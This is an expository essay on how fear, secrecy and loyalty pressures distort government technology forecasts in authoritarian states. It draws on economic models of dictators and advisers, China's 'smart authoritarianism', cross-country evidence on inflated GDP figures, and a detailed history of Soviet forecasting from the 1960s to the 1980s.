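# How political limits on forecasting affect authoritarian states' AI strategy

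## How fear of bad news can distort a government's forecasts

Governments use technology forecasts to make practical decisions. A ministry that expects a new kind of machine to matter in ten years funds laboratories and trains engineers now, while a general staff that expects an enemy to get the machine first buys defences or overreacts. How much a government spends on artificial intelligence (AI), and how dangerous it thinks AI is, likewise depends partly on where its own experts say the technology is going.

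Forecasters in authoritarian states often work under political constraint, meaning any penalty, ban, secrecy rule or official doctrine that changes which forecasts people make, report or believe. Pluralistic forecasting is at the other end of the scale. Several independent groups forecast the same question, are free to disagree, and have their answers compared openly, at least inside government. Most states fall somewhere in between, since democracies also have secrets and ministers who take offence easily, and some dictatorships fund rival institutes.

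People have long suspected that dictatorships misjudge the future, but testing this requires a more specific claim. If the suspicion is right, then when two governments with similar experts and similar access to the facts assess the same technology, the one that punishes unwelcome forecasts should make larger errors. Its errors should lean towards what its leaders want or dread to hear, and should shrink when it lets rival forecasters work. Accurate forecasts from closed systems, or equally bad forecasts from open ones, count against the idea.

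### Four ways a forecast can fail

A leader can end up with a wrong picture of the future in at least four ways:

1. Nobody makes the forecast. The data are secret, or official doctrine already contains the answer, so no prudent person takes up the question.
2. Somebody makes the forecast and nobody passes it up. A superior softens it, or files it.
3. The forecast reaches the top and the leader ignores it.
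4. Subordinates exaggerate to please a worried leader. He asks for signs of a threat, and they find him some.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Funding a second institute helps if nobody was studying the question, but not if the leader already has the right answer and dislikes it. Protecting analysts who report bad news helps only if they have findings to report. Exaggeration also causes the opposite error from silence, so a regime that suffers from both can underestimate one danger and overreact to another in the same year.

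China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, is the standard example of officials withholding bad news from their superiors. The economist David Yang describes it in *China* (2024), a survey of how the country's rulers manage their officials. Local officials feared purges, so they sent inaccurate reports to the central government and sometimes exaggerated good conditions to show loyalty. The central government misallocated food, and an estimated 30 million people died between 1959 and 1961.

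### Why people keep quiet, and why rulers let them

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name, the dictator's dilemma. In a work of that title, Wintrobe (1998) began with the point that a ruler can't use force or money to learn what his subjects think. He can command worship, but he can't tell whether it is sincere. Wintrobe's example is Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it and their envoys begged him to sing after dinner, which convinced him that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music.

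The more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him. Wintrobe added that this should make a powerful dictator more insecure than a weak one. He was writing about loyalty, though, so his argument applies to a technical forecast, such as an estimate of next decade's computing power, only where the forecast has become a test of loyalty. That can happen when the leader has staked his reputation on a programme. If he doesn't care which design wins, engineers have little to fear from saying which one they expect to win.

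Even on its home ground the dilemma is less general than it sounds. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, built a small mathematical model to find out when it bites. A ruler is either popular or not, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people cheer too. If *p* is the chance that he was popular to begin with, then after hearing cheers the chance is

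*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose 40% of citizens support a ruler (*p*) and all of them cheer him in public. In a mild regime, where 10% of opponents also cheer out of fear (*q*), a citizen who cheers has an 87% chance of being a supporter. In a harsh regime, where 90% of opponents cheer, that chance is only 43%, so the ruler learns little from the cheering.

Repression has a second effect in the model, since it makes calling out the security forces cheaper. Put the two together and there is no dilemma at all in the mildest regimes: cheers are believable, the opposition believes them, and the ruler is safe without lifting a finger. In very harsh regimes he disbelieves the cheers and sends in the police whether or not there is a threat. In between, if he was unlikely to be popular in the first place, he gambles that the support is real. Gehlbach and colleagues offer Nicolae Ceauşescu as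 the man who lost that bet. The Romanian leader walked out to address a crowd in Bucharest in late 1989, looked astonished when it jeered, and was dead within four days. (Ceauşescu's Romania is an awkward fit for the "moderately repressive" case, but the astonishment is on film.)

In the model, the ruler of a harsh regime knows his information is worth little. He calls out the police against dangers that may not exist because he has little to lose by doing so. By the same logic, he would overreact to a foreign technology when precautions take little money or effort. A large weapons or computing programme is expensive, so the model gives less reason to expect him to overreact by starting one.

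The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing views that one doesn't privately hold. *Now out of Never* (1991) uses the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised leaders, participants and observers. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about how weak those governments were.

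A hypothetical group of ten people shows how mass protest can come as a surprise. All ten detest the government. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. On Monday, only the first person protests. On Tuesday, the second has a bad day and decides that one companion is enough. That brings out the third, who brings out the fourth, and by evening all ten are protesting, though their private opinions have barely changed. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran stressed that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer personally for it, which is some reason to expect them to stop quickly once they can.

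The same thing could happen among engineers who each doubt the official plan, hear no one else question it, and conclude that they are mistaken. But if, as Kuran argues, the information was hidden from everyone, then foreign analysts with free newspapers missed it too, and the surprise of 1989 is poor evidence that closed governments forecast worse than open ones. It is also unclear how precisely the theory has been specified. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book, regretted that the formal model becomes less prominent once the discussion reaches communism in Eastern Europe.

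Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin instead blame the ruler for the bad advice he receives, because he chose his advisers. They first modelled the trade-off between loyalty and competence in a paper on "dictators and their viziers", and *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) extends that work. A leader doesn't know whether he is vulnerable to a challenger, so he appoints a lieutenant to find out and can choose how competent the lieutenant is. But the lieutenant may prefer the challenger. If the lieutenant sees danger and reports that all is safe, the leader takes no precautions and falls, and the challenger rewards the lieutenant.

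In an invented example, loyal service is worth 1 to a lieutenant and a failed betrayal loses him 1. An able lieutenant who is certain the leader is in danger risks nothing by lying, so he betrays the leader whenever the challenger's reward is above 1. A dull lieutenant sees the same warning sign but thinks it has only a 50% chance of being right. He would suffer if he lied and the leader turned out to be safe, so he betrays only for a reward above 3. His uncertainty keeps him loyal at rewards between 1 and 3, when the able lieutenant would betray.

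Repression makes the problem worse over time. A leader who has crushed his opponents can expect the same treatment if he falls. With more to lose, he puts more weight on loyalty and accepts less capable advisers. Egorov and Sonin predict that a dictator may start out with brilliant advisers and end up with loyal ones. They cite four empirical studies, published between 2015 and 2022, that found this trade-off between loyalty and competence in practice. They also mention cases that don't fit. Francisco Franco brought in competent technocrats in the late 1950s, two decades into his rule, and the United States, a working democracy, badly underestimated the costs of invading Iraq in 2003. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the original version a "toy model", useful for showing roughly how things work but often impractical for precise estimates.

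A dictator who notices that his forecasts are bad has good reason to fix them if Wintrobe is right, but if Egorov and Sonin are right, he may leave them alone because he fears the people who could fix them.

### A worked example

To estimate how much damage a frightened adviser does, suppose that trouble, such as a rival's breakthrough or the failure of a prized programme, has a prior probability of 30%. The adviser studies the signs and reads them correctly 80% of the time, whether or not trouble is coming.

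If he reports honestly, he warns of trouble in 38% of cases: 24% where it is really coming and 14% where he has misread the signs. In the other 62% he says all is well, and he is wrong in 6% of all cases. After an honest "all is well", the leader can therefore lower the estimated chance of trouble from 30% to 6 in 62, or about 10%.

If the adviser is nervous and passes on only a quarter of the bad news he sees, the leader gets a warning in 9.5% of cases and hears "all is well" in the other 90.5%. In 24% of all cases, the leader hears "all is well" even though trouble is coming. The chance of trouble after that report is therefore 24 in 90.5, or about 27%. The leader's estimate was 30% before he heard it, so he has learned almost nothing.

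The adviser could instead make the opposite mistake. He would pass on all the bad news, but would also report half of his reassuring findings as warnings to satisfy an anxious boss.

| Adviser | How often he warns | Chance of trouble after a warning | Chance of trouble after "all is well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 38% | 63% | 10% |
| Hides three-quarters of bad news | 9.5% | 63% | 27% |
| Inflates half of good news | 69% | 39% | 10% |

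A leader who trusts the nervous adviser will think the risk is 10% when it is 27%. A leader who knows that the adviser filters out bad news can discount the report and avoid false confidence, but he still won't get the missing warnings. If he offers a bonus for bad news, he risks moving from the second row of the table to the third.

Independent views help with ordinary error because advisers who read the signs separately make different mistakes. If three honest advisers judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority view is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If two of them copy the first, the leader still receives three opinions, but the accuracy falls back to 80%.

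Fear can make a majority vote of advisers less likely to warn of trouble than a single adviser. If a nervous adviser sees real trouble coming 80% of the time but speaks up on only a quarter of those occasions, he warns the leader 20% of the time. A majority vote of three such advisers produces a warning only about 10% of the time, because most of them usually keep quiet. The leader would do better to treat a warning from any one adviser as sufficient, which catches 49% of the real cases but raises a false alarm in 14% of the calm ones. Even the 49% figure assumes that the advisers decide independently whether to speak. Advisers who serve the same ruler tend to fear the same subjects, so all three may stay silent on the question that matters most.

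The numbers in this example are made up, and the conclusion depends on them. If the adviser hid a tenth of the bad news instead of three-quarters, the leader would be barely worse off than with an honest adviser. Anyone who argues that closed regimes misjudge technology therefore needs evidence of how much bad news is actually suppressed in them, and critics of the theory have a good deal to say about that.

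### The case for smart authoritarianism

Egorov and Sonin (2024) later wrote that dictators end up in an informational vacuum "almost as a rule", with agencies that fail to gather and process information and are often designed to do the opposite. China is an obvious challenge to this claim.

In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that China's leaders found a way around what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, the older view that a ruler must either keep tight control and stagnate or loosen control and risk losing power. They kept firm political control but opened selected parts of the economy, trained a large skilled workforce, and let scientists and businesspeople join research networks abroad. They also tolerated what she calls a bounded form of pluralism, in which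 private firms, private media and good universities operate under party oversight. This lets ideas circulate and helps the party learn about problems. Censors rely more on delay and distraction than on bans.

Lind notes that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. Its firms lead or compete with the leaders in electric vehicles, telecommunications and drones, and companies around the world are adopting its AI models. Twenty years earlier, Lind writes, few observers expected any of this. Analysts in free countries could argue freely with one another, yet they also badly misjudged where Chinese technology was going, and by her account many were slow to stop seeing China as a copycat.

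In what Yang calls Autocracy 2.0, roughly from the 1980s to the early 2010s, China's rulers tolerated millions of politically sensitive social media posts, thousands of street protests a year and competitive village elections, though they could have stopped all three. The usual explanation is that complaints showed them where officials were corrupt and where unrest was coming. Local officials competed for promotion largely on economic growth, which gave them a reason to find out what worked, and those who came up with distinctive local policies that succeeded were much more likely to rise. Protests that got out of hand could cost an official his promotion, so the central government could watch one visible number instead of demanding a candid report on everything that might cause unrest.

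Arguments about dictators and bad news give too little attention to provincial experiments. A state that lets many provinces try different things doesn't need an accurate forecast of which one will succeed, because it can wait and copy whatever works best. On this view, forecasting is only one way to cope with an uncertain future, and a regime can be bad at it without suffering much harm.

This is a strong case, but it has gaps when applied to forecasting. The channels Yang describes carry news about potholes, pollution and corrupt mayors. They tell the centre about the people below it, but they don't oblige a leader to hear that his own favourite programme is a mistake. Experiments are also a poor substitute for foresight when a country gets only one try, as in a war or a single enormous investment. Success in making products doesn't show that the leadership foresaw their importance, though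 the list of products would probably be less impressive if political constraint did great damage to technical judgement.

Yang himself doubts that the arrangement will last. More than 4.71 million officials have been arrested or had their careers derailed in an anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012. Since then, loyally carrying out central policy has become a much stronger predictor of promotion, and local innovation is rewarded less. Egorov and Sonin's model predicts this shift from competence to loyalty under a long-serving ruler. Lind grants that the doubters may eventually prove right but thinks it would be irresponsible to plan on it.

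### What official numbers show across countries

Comparing many countries at once avoids cherry-picking. In the best-known comparison of this kind, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared the economic growth that governments report with satellite records of their countries' light at night. Light rises with economic activity and is very hard to fake. Martinez used data from 184 countries for 1992 to 2013, sorted regimes by the Freedom House index of political freedom, and measured how much reported GDP rises for a given increase in light.

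Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly GDP growth by about 35%, so that a true 2% becomes a reported 2.7%. Differences in economic structure or level of development don't explain the overstatement, and it varies in ways that suggest lying. An early draft of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), found more overstatement in years of low growth and before elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported his finding that there is less overstatement where an autocracy has an elected legislature, a central bank with authority over monetary policy, or a constitutional court. In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said the overstatement appears in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can check, but not in trade figures, which the trading partner also records.

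That last finding is useful beyond GDP because it suggests that even an unfree government reports honestly when someone else has the same data.

*Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists the main faults in the satellite data: sensors that max out over bright cities, light that spills into neighbouring areas, and changes from one satellite system to the next. The paper's corrected series tracks local development in poor countries better than the raw series does, especially over time. These faults would undermine Martinez's result only if they affected autocracies and democracies differently, which is possible because the two differ in where and how they build.

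A bigger problem is that Martinez measured what governments publish, and a government can lie to the public while keeping accurate records for itself. Yang notes in a footnote that outsiders don't know what China's central government learns about local economies beyond the published figures. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, is said to have admitted that the official GDP numbers were unreliable, which suggests that at least one senior leader wasn't deceived. At the other extreme, Stalin's government executed the officials who ran the 1937 census because it disliked their findings, so other officials would have had reason to fear reporting accurate figures even internally.

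GDP figures also describe the past. The most direct evidence would come from comparing the accuracy of official forecasts in democracies and autocracies, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Existing research shows that forecasters are too optimistic even where they have nothing to fear. *Electoral cycles in macroeconomic forecasts*, a working paper from Sweden's central bank, found that governments in the United States, Britain and Sweden overestimate short-term growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points during election campaigns. A chart by Veronique de Rugy in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* shows the economist Jeffrey Frankel's results for 33 countries. Official forecasts of the budget balance missed by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, and Frankel found that the errors tended to be optimistic.

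The International Monetary Fund (IMF) answers to no electorate and has little to fear from any one government. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the IMF's short-term growth forecasts. But the IMF's forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high, and in up to half of countries they were less accurate than assuming that recent average growth would continue.

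Long-range official forecasts tend to be too optimistic everywhere, and more so the further ahead they look. A Soviet or Chinese plan that overestimated progress over fifteen years is therefore evidence of fear only if it did so by more than a free country's plan over the same period. Martinez's figure of 0.7 points on a 2% growth rate is well above the 0.1 to 0.3 points that democratic governments add to their forecasts at election time. This only hints at a real difference, because Martinez's figure measures exaggeration in reports of past growth rather than in forecasts.

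### Why case histories mislead

Without a direct comparison, most of the evidence comes from particular regimes, and the sample is skewed toward ones that failed. Historians can read East German and Soviet files largely because those states collapsed, while governments that survived keep their files closed. Lists of famous blunders have the same defect. Egorov and Sonin open with Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falklands and Saddam Hussein's seizure of Kuwait. These cases illustrate how disasters happen, but they can't show how often dictators decide badly, because nobody has compiled a matching list of wars that dictators sensibly chose not to start.

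The archives also record some of the four failures better than others. A warning that a leader ignored leaves a document, often dated and signed. A warning that a deputy minister toned down may leave two drafts, if someone kept the first. A forecast that nobody dared to make leaves no record. Historians will therefore overestimate how often leaders ignored warnings and underestimate how often people were afraid to make a forecast at all.

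Some of those who predicted correctly were also lucky. In the worked example, 37% of an honest adviser's warnings are false alarms. Any large bureaucracy produces many forecasts, and after the event someone can always find one that came true. Before blaming the leader for ignoring it, one needs to know how many similar warnings he had received that proved false.

People who worked inside a failed system have good reason to say that they saw the truth and were ignored. They may well be right, and Soviet forecasters' own testimony is hard to do without, but a planner whose forecasts were simply wrong would tell much the same story. A memorandum written before the event is better evidence than a memoir written afterward. A complete run of one office's memoranda, including the wrong forecasts, would be better still.

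## The Soviet forecasting movement and the state programme that replaced it

The Soviet Union planned its economy years ahead from the 1920s onward, but under Stalin nobody could treat the future as an open question. In 1924–28 the economist Vladimir Bazarov proposed that planners start from the problems they could see coming and work out goals from there, much as technological forecasters do now. Stalin's government then shut down the social sciences until the mid-1950s, and Bazarov's idea didn't return to the literature until the 1980s. That left "scientific communism", the official doctrine that history was heading for communism.

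Much of the evidence on how forecasting came back is the first-hand account of Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, a historian and sociologist who helped lead the revival and was later silenced by the authorities for a year and a half. His account is a chapter in *Futures Studies in the European Ex Socialist Countries* (Bestuzhev-Lada, Kalas Kőszegi and colleagues, 2001).

In 1961 the Communist Party promised communism by 1980. This led scientists in many fields to think about where their own subjects might be by then, according to Kortelainen's (2024) Finnish review of the research, *Tulevaisuudentutkimus Neuvostoliitossa*. In 1965 the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, announced that scientific forecasting would guide Soviet planning. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who has studied the planning bodies' archives, writes in *Perspectives on the History of Forecasting* (Natale and Atanasiu 2025) that he hoped for quicker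 decisions and an economy that could catch up with the West.

In 1966 a party congress added social questions to economic planning and asked for a "scientific base". The response took the leadership by surprise. By the end of the decade, in Bestuzhev-Lada's account, about a thousand forecasting units were at work in research institutes, large factories and government offices. The movement's leaders claimed at least 4,000 active participants, more than 800 of them in Moscow, and perhaps ten times as many students and listeners. Forecasters set up their own associations and held congresses of over a thousand people almost every year. They also published 14 issues of an illegal independent monthly, *Voprosy prognozirovaniya* ("Problems of Forecasting"). These figures come from the movement itself, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

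### Why engineers could forecast and sociologists could not

The movement's supporters deliberately chose the slogan "scientific and technical forecasting" because forecasts about subjects such as machine tools did not challenge party doctrine. A forecast about Soviet society was unnecessary if it agreed with the party and could get the forecaster into trouble if it didn't. Supporters had to argue with Marxist hardliners for three years to establish even this limited kind of forecasting. About two-thirds of the new units and publications dealt with science and engineering, nearly a quarter with economics and about a tenth with town planning, while sociology, politics and population had around one per cent each. This officially approved forecasting became known across the Soviet bloc as "prognostics", to distinguish it from Western "futurology".

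Forecasting technical subjects wasn't entirely safe either. Bestuzhev-Lada argues that Soviet officials took any description of a problem as a question about who was to blame. Each problem was some official's responsibility, and he faced punishment if his solution failed, so a forecast of a problem he couldn't solve looked like an accusation. By that reasoning, even a forecast of coal shortages would have been risky, because the coal minister could take it as blame.

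For a short time, though, people could publish fairly freely. *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values* (Ikle, 1971) cites two Soviet articles as examples. In 1969 R. A. Safarov recommended in a Moscow law journal that several centres compete in making social forecasts, to guard against institutional interests and preconceptions, an idea close to pluralistic forecasting. A year later A. M. Gendin hinted in the country's main philosophy journal that the economic plan was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Factories do what the plan predicts, planners conclude that the plan was right, and nobody asks whether a different plan would have been better.

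Ikle, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, took the criticism further than a Soviet author could. He argued to Soviet and East European sociologists that planners who present a single forecast of society as inevitable are protecting their own preferences against those of the next generation. He also told them that their Western colleagues could comfortably consider a much wider range of futures.

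### The repression of 1970–71

In 1968, during the Prague Spring, Czechoslovakia's Communist leaders relaxed censorship and began to reform their system. The Soviet Union invaded that August. The reforms had frightened Soviet leaders by showing how quickly officially permitted change could escape the party's control, and Soviet forecasting had also grown out of official permission.

From 1969 the authorities rolled back Kosygin's reforms, and in 1970–71 they cracked down on the social sciences. By Bestuzhev-Lada's account, they dismissed hundreds of scholars who had protested against the invasion and forbade them to publish, teach, or contact colleagues in other cities and countries. He calls this "home arrest". His own lasted eighteen months, but for some of his colleagues it lasted until 1991. B. Tardov, another leader of the forecasting movement, received the same treatment. Aleksei Rumyantsev,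 the vice-president of the Academy of Sciences who had made room for forecasting, sociology and mathematical economics, lost his post.

Most of the hundreds were in trouble for opposing an invasion, not for making unwelcome forecasts. Rindzevičiūtė's *The future as an intellectual technology in the Soviet Union* describes the well-documented case of the philosopher Georgii Shchedrovitskii. In 1968 he signed a letter supporting two dissidents. The following March the party expelled him and his design institute dismissed him. His books on design methods didn't appear as planned. Yet he kept giving talks at the institutes that did the state's forecasting and systems research, because the authorities distrusted his discussion circle but did not object to his science. Bestuzhev-Lada's punishment is better evidence that organising forecasters was an offence in itself, though even he describes it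 as part of the wider purge.

### How the Complex Programme worked

The leadership still wanted forecasts. In 1971 the party's Central Committee called for forecasts of science and technology, population and natural resources to improve long-range planning. The following year the government created the Complex Programme of Scientific-Technical Progress. By 1976 this had grown into a permanent system under the Academy of Sciences, the construction ministry and Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. Bestuzhev-Lada describes each round roughly as follows:

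1. More than fifty commissions divided up the future between them, from branches of industry to international relations, education and culture. Each had 30 to 70 members, mostly directors and other senior officials.
2. The members' subordinates wrote drafts, and several layers of superiors edited them.
3. Each commission produced a top-secret forecast for its own branch, looking twenty years ahead and asking for more money.
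4. Gosplan was supposed to turn the forecasts into ten-year programmes and then into the next five-year plan.

The rounds took place in 1972–74, 1976–78, 1982–84 and 1986–88. Gosplan began work on a plan two or three years before it came into force, so the forecasts could have arrived in time to be useful.

Bestuzhev-Lada estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 people took part, and calls them "quasi-futurists" who had no idea how to forecast. Kortelainen reports an estimate of 800 to 2,000 scientists and researchers. The two estimates may cover different groups of people. Fifty commissions of 30 to 70 members each come to between 1,500 and 3,500 people, and Bestuzhev-Lada's figure includes everyone who wrote a draft for the commissions.

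He says that Gosplan's officials ignored the forecasts and planned "from the achieved level", adding a little to the previous year's output, and that the Kremlin then ignored the plans.

The evidence from inside Gosplan is different. *Практики работы Госплана СССР в брежневский период* (Safronov, 2021), a study of Gosplan's working methods, draws on its archives and two long interviews with Vladimir Kossov, who worked there from 1966 to 1981, mostly as deputy head of the department that assembled the overall plan. Planners compared options for future years using the Gosplan computing centre's 18-sector model of the Soviet economy. The Complex Programme supplied the justification for the model's coefficients, which are figures for how much of one product it takes to make another.

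A hypothetical example with a single industry shows why these numbers mattered. Suppose that making one rouble's worth of machinery uses up 40 kopecks' worth of other machinery. To leave 100 roubles' worth for the rest of the economy, the industry must produce 100 / (1 − 0.40), or about 167 roubles' worth. If forecasters expect better technology to cut the 40 kopecks to 35, the model gives a target of only 100 / (1 − 0.35), or about 154. But if the saving never comes, 154 roubles of output leaves only 92 for the rest of the economy, so the optimistic forecast of technical progress leads to a shortage a few years later.

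Kossov also considers it a cliché that Gosplan just added two per cent to the previous year's figures. Gosplan kept around a thousand balance sheets for individual products and tried to make production of the scarce ones grow faster. Kossov and Bestuzhev-Lada both have their own pasts to defend, but Kossov saw the planning process from the inside, so his evidence is better on whether planners used anything from the Complex Programme.

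Using a coefficient did not mean acting on a warning, however. Kossov said that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, took all the important decisions and Gosplan worked out how to carry them out. Gosplan's chairman, Nikolai Baibakov, had learned his trade under Stalin, who once sent him to Tatarstan with the message that if there was no oil there would be no Comrade Baibakov. He still told a meeting chaired by Kosygin that, because of subsidies, every extra tonne of meat made the budget deficit worse, but nobody there supported him. When he brought up hidden inflation, there was a tremendous row, but no action followed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he apologised to his former staff, saying that they had kept telling him important things and he had been unable to do anything about them.

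### Requests for money and missing information

Kossov's evidence supports the claim that forecasts also served as bids for money. Gosplan's specialists knew every factory in the branch they lobbied for, and routinely asked for more investment than it needed. Kossov saw no corruption in this. If a specialist asked for too little, a factory might never be finished, while asking for too much did him little harm. The same caution made specialists wary of new technology, which, unlike a familiar process, might fail to meet the plan. Regional design institutes exaggerated the merits of proposed factories because each wanted them built on its own territory.

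Departments in any government ask for more than they need, and optimism about a project helps get it funded, so most of this has little to do with fear of the leader. The Soviet version was worse because no one outside the branch could check the figures.

Secrecy was largely responsible for that. Economic forecasters at Gosplan needed statistics to circulate freely, but the rules forbade it. Rindzevičiūtė found that this made forecasts for individual branches technically flawed, because forecasters couldn't take account of developments in connected branches. Someone forecasting how many computers would be made, for instance, would need to know what the electronics industry expected to produce. Political constraints can therefore make forecasts worse even when every forecaster is honest and his superiors don't mind bad news.

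### What superiors changed and censors cut

Forecasters knew what their superiors feared and left out anything that looked like a problem. The head of department then "corrected" the draft to suit the official above him, who did the same for the next level up. According to Bestuzhev-Lada, several levels of management did this to every secret forecast, and concrete estimates were lost in what he calls froth. People could speak more frankly at working meetings, but any hardliner in the room might inform on them.

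Social forecasters faced an extra difficulty in collecting data. In 1976 a sociologist remarked that when Gosplan asked his institute to describe the Soviet way of life, the institute surveyed Gosplan's own experts and sent their opinions back to them. Rindzevičiūtė's 2025 chapter also describes a survey of young people's needs that included only members of the party's youth organisation, because the researchers didn't consider anyone else reliable. Honest figures on divorce, addiction and poverty would have been unwelcome, and researchers didn't study drug use until 1986–87.

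Forecasts meant for publication had to go through the censor. More than 500 Soviet books on forecasting came out between 1966 and 1991, and almost all were about how to forecast. Bestuzhev-Lada could think of only three or four that contained reasonably concrete predictions, including one of his own. He also listed what happened to the six main projects of the social forecasting unit at the Institute of Sociology, where he worked.

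| Project | Years | What the published book left out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting in sociological research | 1969–78 | Everything except the most general trends |
| Social needs of young people | 1969–78 | Nearly all the concrete forecasts, and young people's own estimates |
| Indicators of the Soviet way of life | 1976–80 | Every forecast |
| Expected social problems | 1981–84 | Everything except commonplace phrases |
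| Desirable social goals | 1984–87 | Most of the substance on work, family, health and education |
| Social innovations | 1987–90 | The most radical proposals |

The table shows what the public missed, but the unit also sent the Central Committee's science department a confidential report on each of the six projects. Senior officials could also read Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000* and Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, two American bestsellers about the future that appeared in Russian only in secret editions for them. Other authors published concrete forecasts by attacking "bourgeois futurology", which let them describe Western predictions at length as long as they portrayed capitalism unfavourably and the Soviet future favourably.

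### How the forecasts turned out

Bestuzhev-Lada says that Soviet institutions produced tens of thousands of secret technological forecasts in twenty-five years, but he quotes no figures from them. His chapter therefore can't be used to check Soviet forecasts of computing power or electronics against what happened. The archival record does contain some less precise predictions about automation, leisure and energy.

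In April 1972 K. Ananichev, a department head at the State Committee for Science and Technology, told a Japanese delegation that the future Soviet economy would conserve resources and have a fully automated service sector. He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to disprove, but progress was slow. According to a report the committee's chairman signed in 1979, more than 50 million people, half the workforce in material production, had manual and mostly low-skilled jobs. Time-use forecasts also suggested that leisure would grow as the country became post-industrial. A group of Moscow architects designed towns around this expected growth, but it did not happen.

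Soviet forecasters were partly repeating what people in free countries also believed, so compulsory optimism is not the only explanation for these errors. Ananichev's picture of a shrinking manual workforce closely resembled that of the American sociologist Daniel Bell, whose *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* appeared a year later.

These experts' expectations for their own computers are the closest thing to a forecast about computing. In 1971 the state approved a forecasting method by the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov and his colleague Gennady Dobrov, and recommended it to ministries. Experts would estimate the chances of technical advances, and computers on OGAS, a planned national network, would keep revising the results as events unfolded. Kortelainen reports that officials wanted to keep control of the process, so the designers had to add complicated ways of weighting the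 experts' opinions. This slowed the work so much that continuous revision never came into use. Sociologists also planned an automated system of social information for 1973–75, but it too came to nothing. In both cases Soviet experts overestimated what they could soon do with computers, though ambitious software projects run late in other countries too.

The secret forecast for energy was gloomier than the public line. In May 1972 Vladimir Kirillin, a deputy prime minister who chaired the State Committee for Science and Technology, warned the Central Committee that coal, oil and gas would run out within 150 years. His report drew on Soviet, West German and French studies. Two months earlier *The Limits to Growth*, a Western computer study of the whole planet, had made a similar warning famous. Soviet commentators angrily rejected that book in public and said that it described only the problems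 of capitalism. Kirillin's forecast runs to 2122, so it's too early to judge its accuracy, but he plainly didn't feel obliged to tell the leadership that socialism was exempt.

### Kirillin's report of 1979

Seven years later Kirillin signed a much broader warning, a secret report that went to the Council of Ministers on 11 December 1979 (Pikhoya, 2016, *Как разваливалась социалистическая экономика в СССР*, "How the socialist economy fell apart in the USSR"). Baibakov, the chairman of Gosplan, was among the others who signed it.

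The signatories reported that productivity growth had fallen from 6.8% in the late-1960s plan period to 3.8% in the late-1970s one. They could name hardly any group of goods for which supply met demand. They estimated the value of purchases that people wanted to make but couldn't at between 25 billion and 90 billion roubles, a wide range that suggests nobody knew the real figure. They also warned of inflation and a shortage of money in the state budget. Their proposed remedies included cuts to housing subsidies, charges five or six times higher for living space above the standard allowance, and more freedom for craftsmen and small cooperatives.

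They wrote this when oil, the country's main export, was approaching 40 dollars a barrel and the leadership could easily have felt comfortable. It is a very clear case of bad news reaching the top of a closed system.

The report led to little action. The Politburo held inconclusive discussions, and the government issued decrees on consumer goods and trade in 1981 and 1982 with no real means of enforcement. Pikhoya argues that giving up the established way of running the economy seemed more frightening than the economy's problems. Kirillin left the government in January 1980, but Baibakov remained head of Gosplan until 1985, so signing the report wasn't enough to end a career.

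The idea of legal small business came back after Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, died in 1982. His successor, Yuri Andropov, set up a small group of economists whose work was so discreet that even Gosplan's deputy chairmen didn't know about it. A decree of February 1985 encouraged individual and cooperative work, and a law of November 1986 recognised it as a legitimate part of the economy. The leadership already had this advice in 1979 and took about seven years to accept it, so a better forecast would not have shortened the delay.

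### Are dictatorship and forecasting incompatible?

Bestuzhev-Lada thinks real forecasting is incompatible in principle with authoritarian rule, though he later limits this claim to totalitarian regimes. He grants that authoritarian governments leave some practical room for real forecasting, which their leaders seldom use. He also admits that decision-makers all over the world resent a futurist who objects to a plan they have already adopted. The strict version of his claim is hard to test because he labels whatever the state did produce "quasi-forecasting", which makes the claim true by definition.

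As a historical claim, it's too strong, and some of the best evidence against it comes from him. From about 1974, forecasters met in the loft of a Moscow aviation institute, in seminars that were neither authorised nor banned. By 1979 they had an official committee with about ten commissions under it. In the 1980s they were again holding congresses of a thousand people, and the state paid for travel and publications. He also isn't always careful with numbers. He writes that 88 kopecks of every rouble of Soviet national income went on the arms race, which would have left only 12 for food, housing and everything else.

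Rindzevičiūtė reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same period, finding that alternative ideas of the future usually developed close to the centre of power, in strategic fields of science and industry. Forecasters described a worsening economy and environment and reported this to the government in secret. In her view, their work weakened the regime from within by exposing that officials really made decisions through informal bargaining between Gosplan and industry managers. Kirillin's two reports fit her account well.

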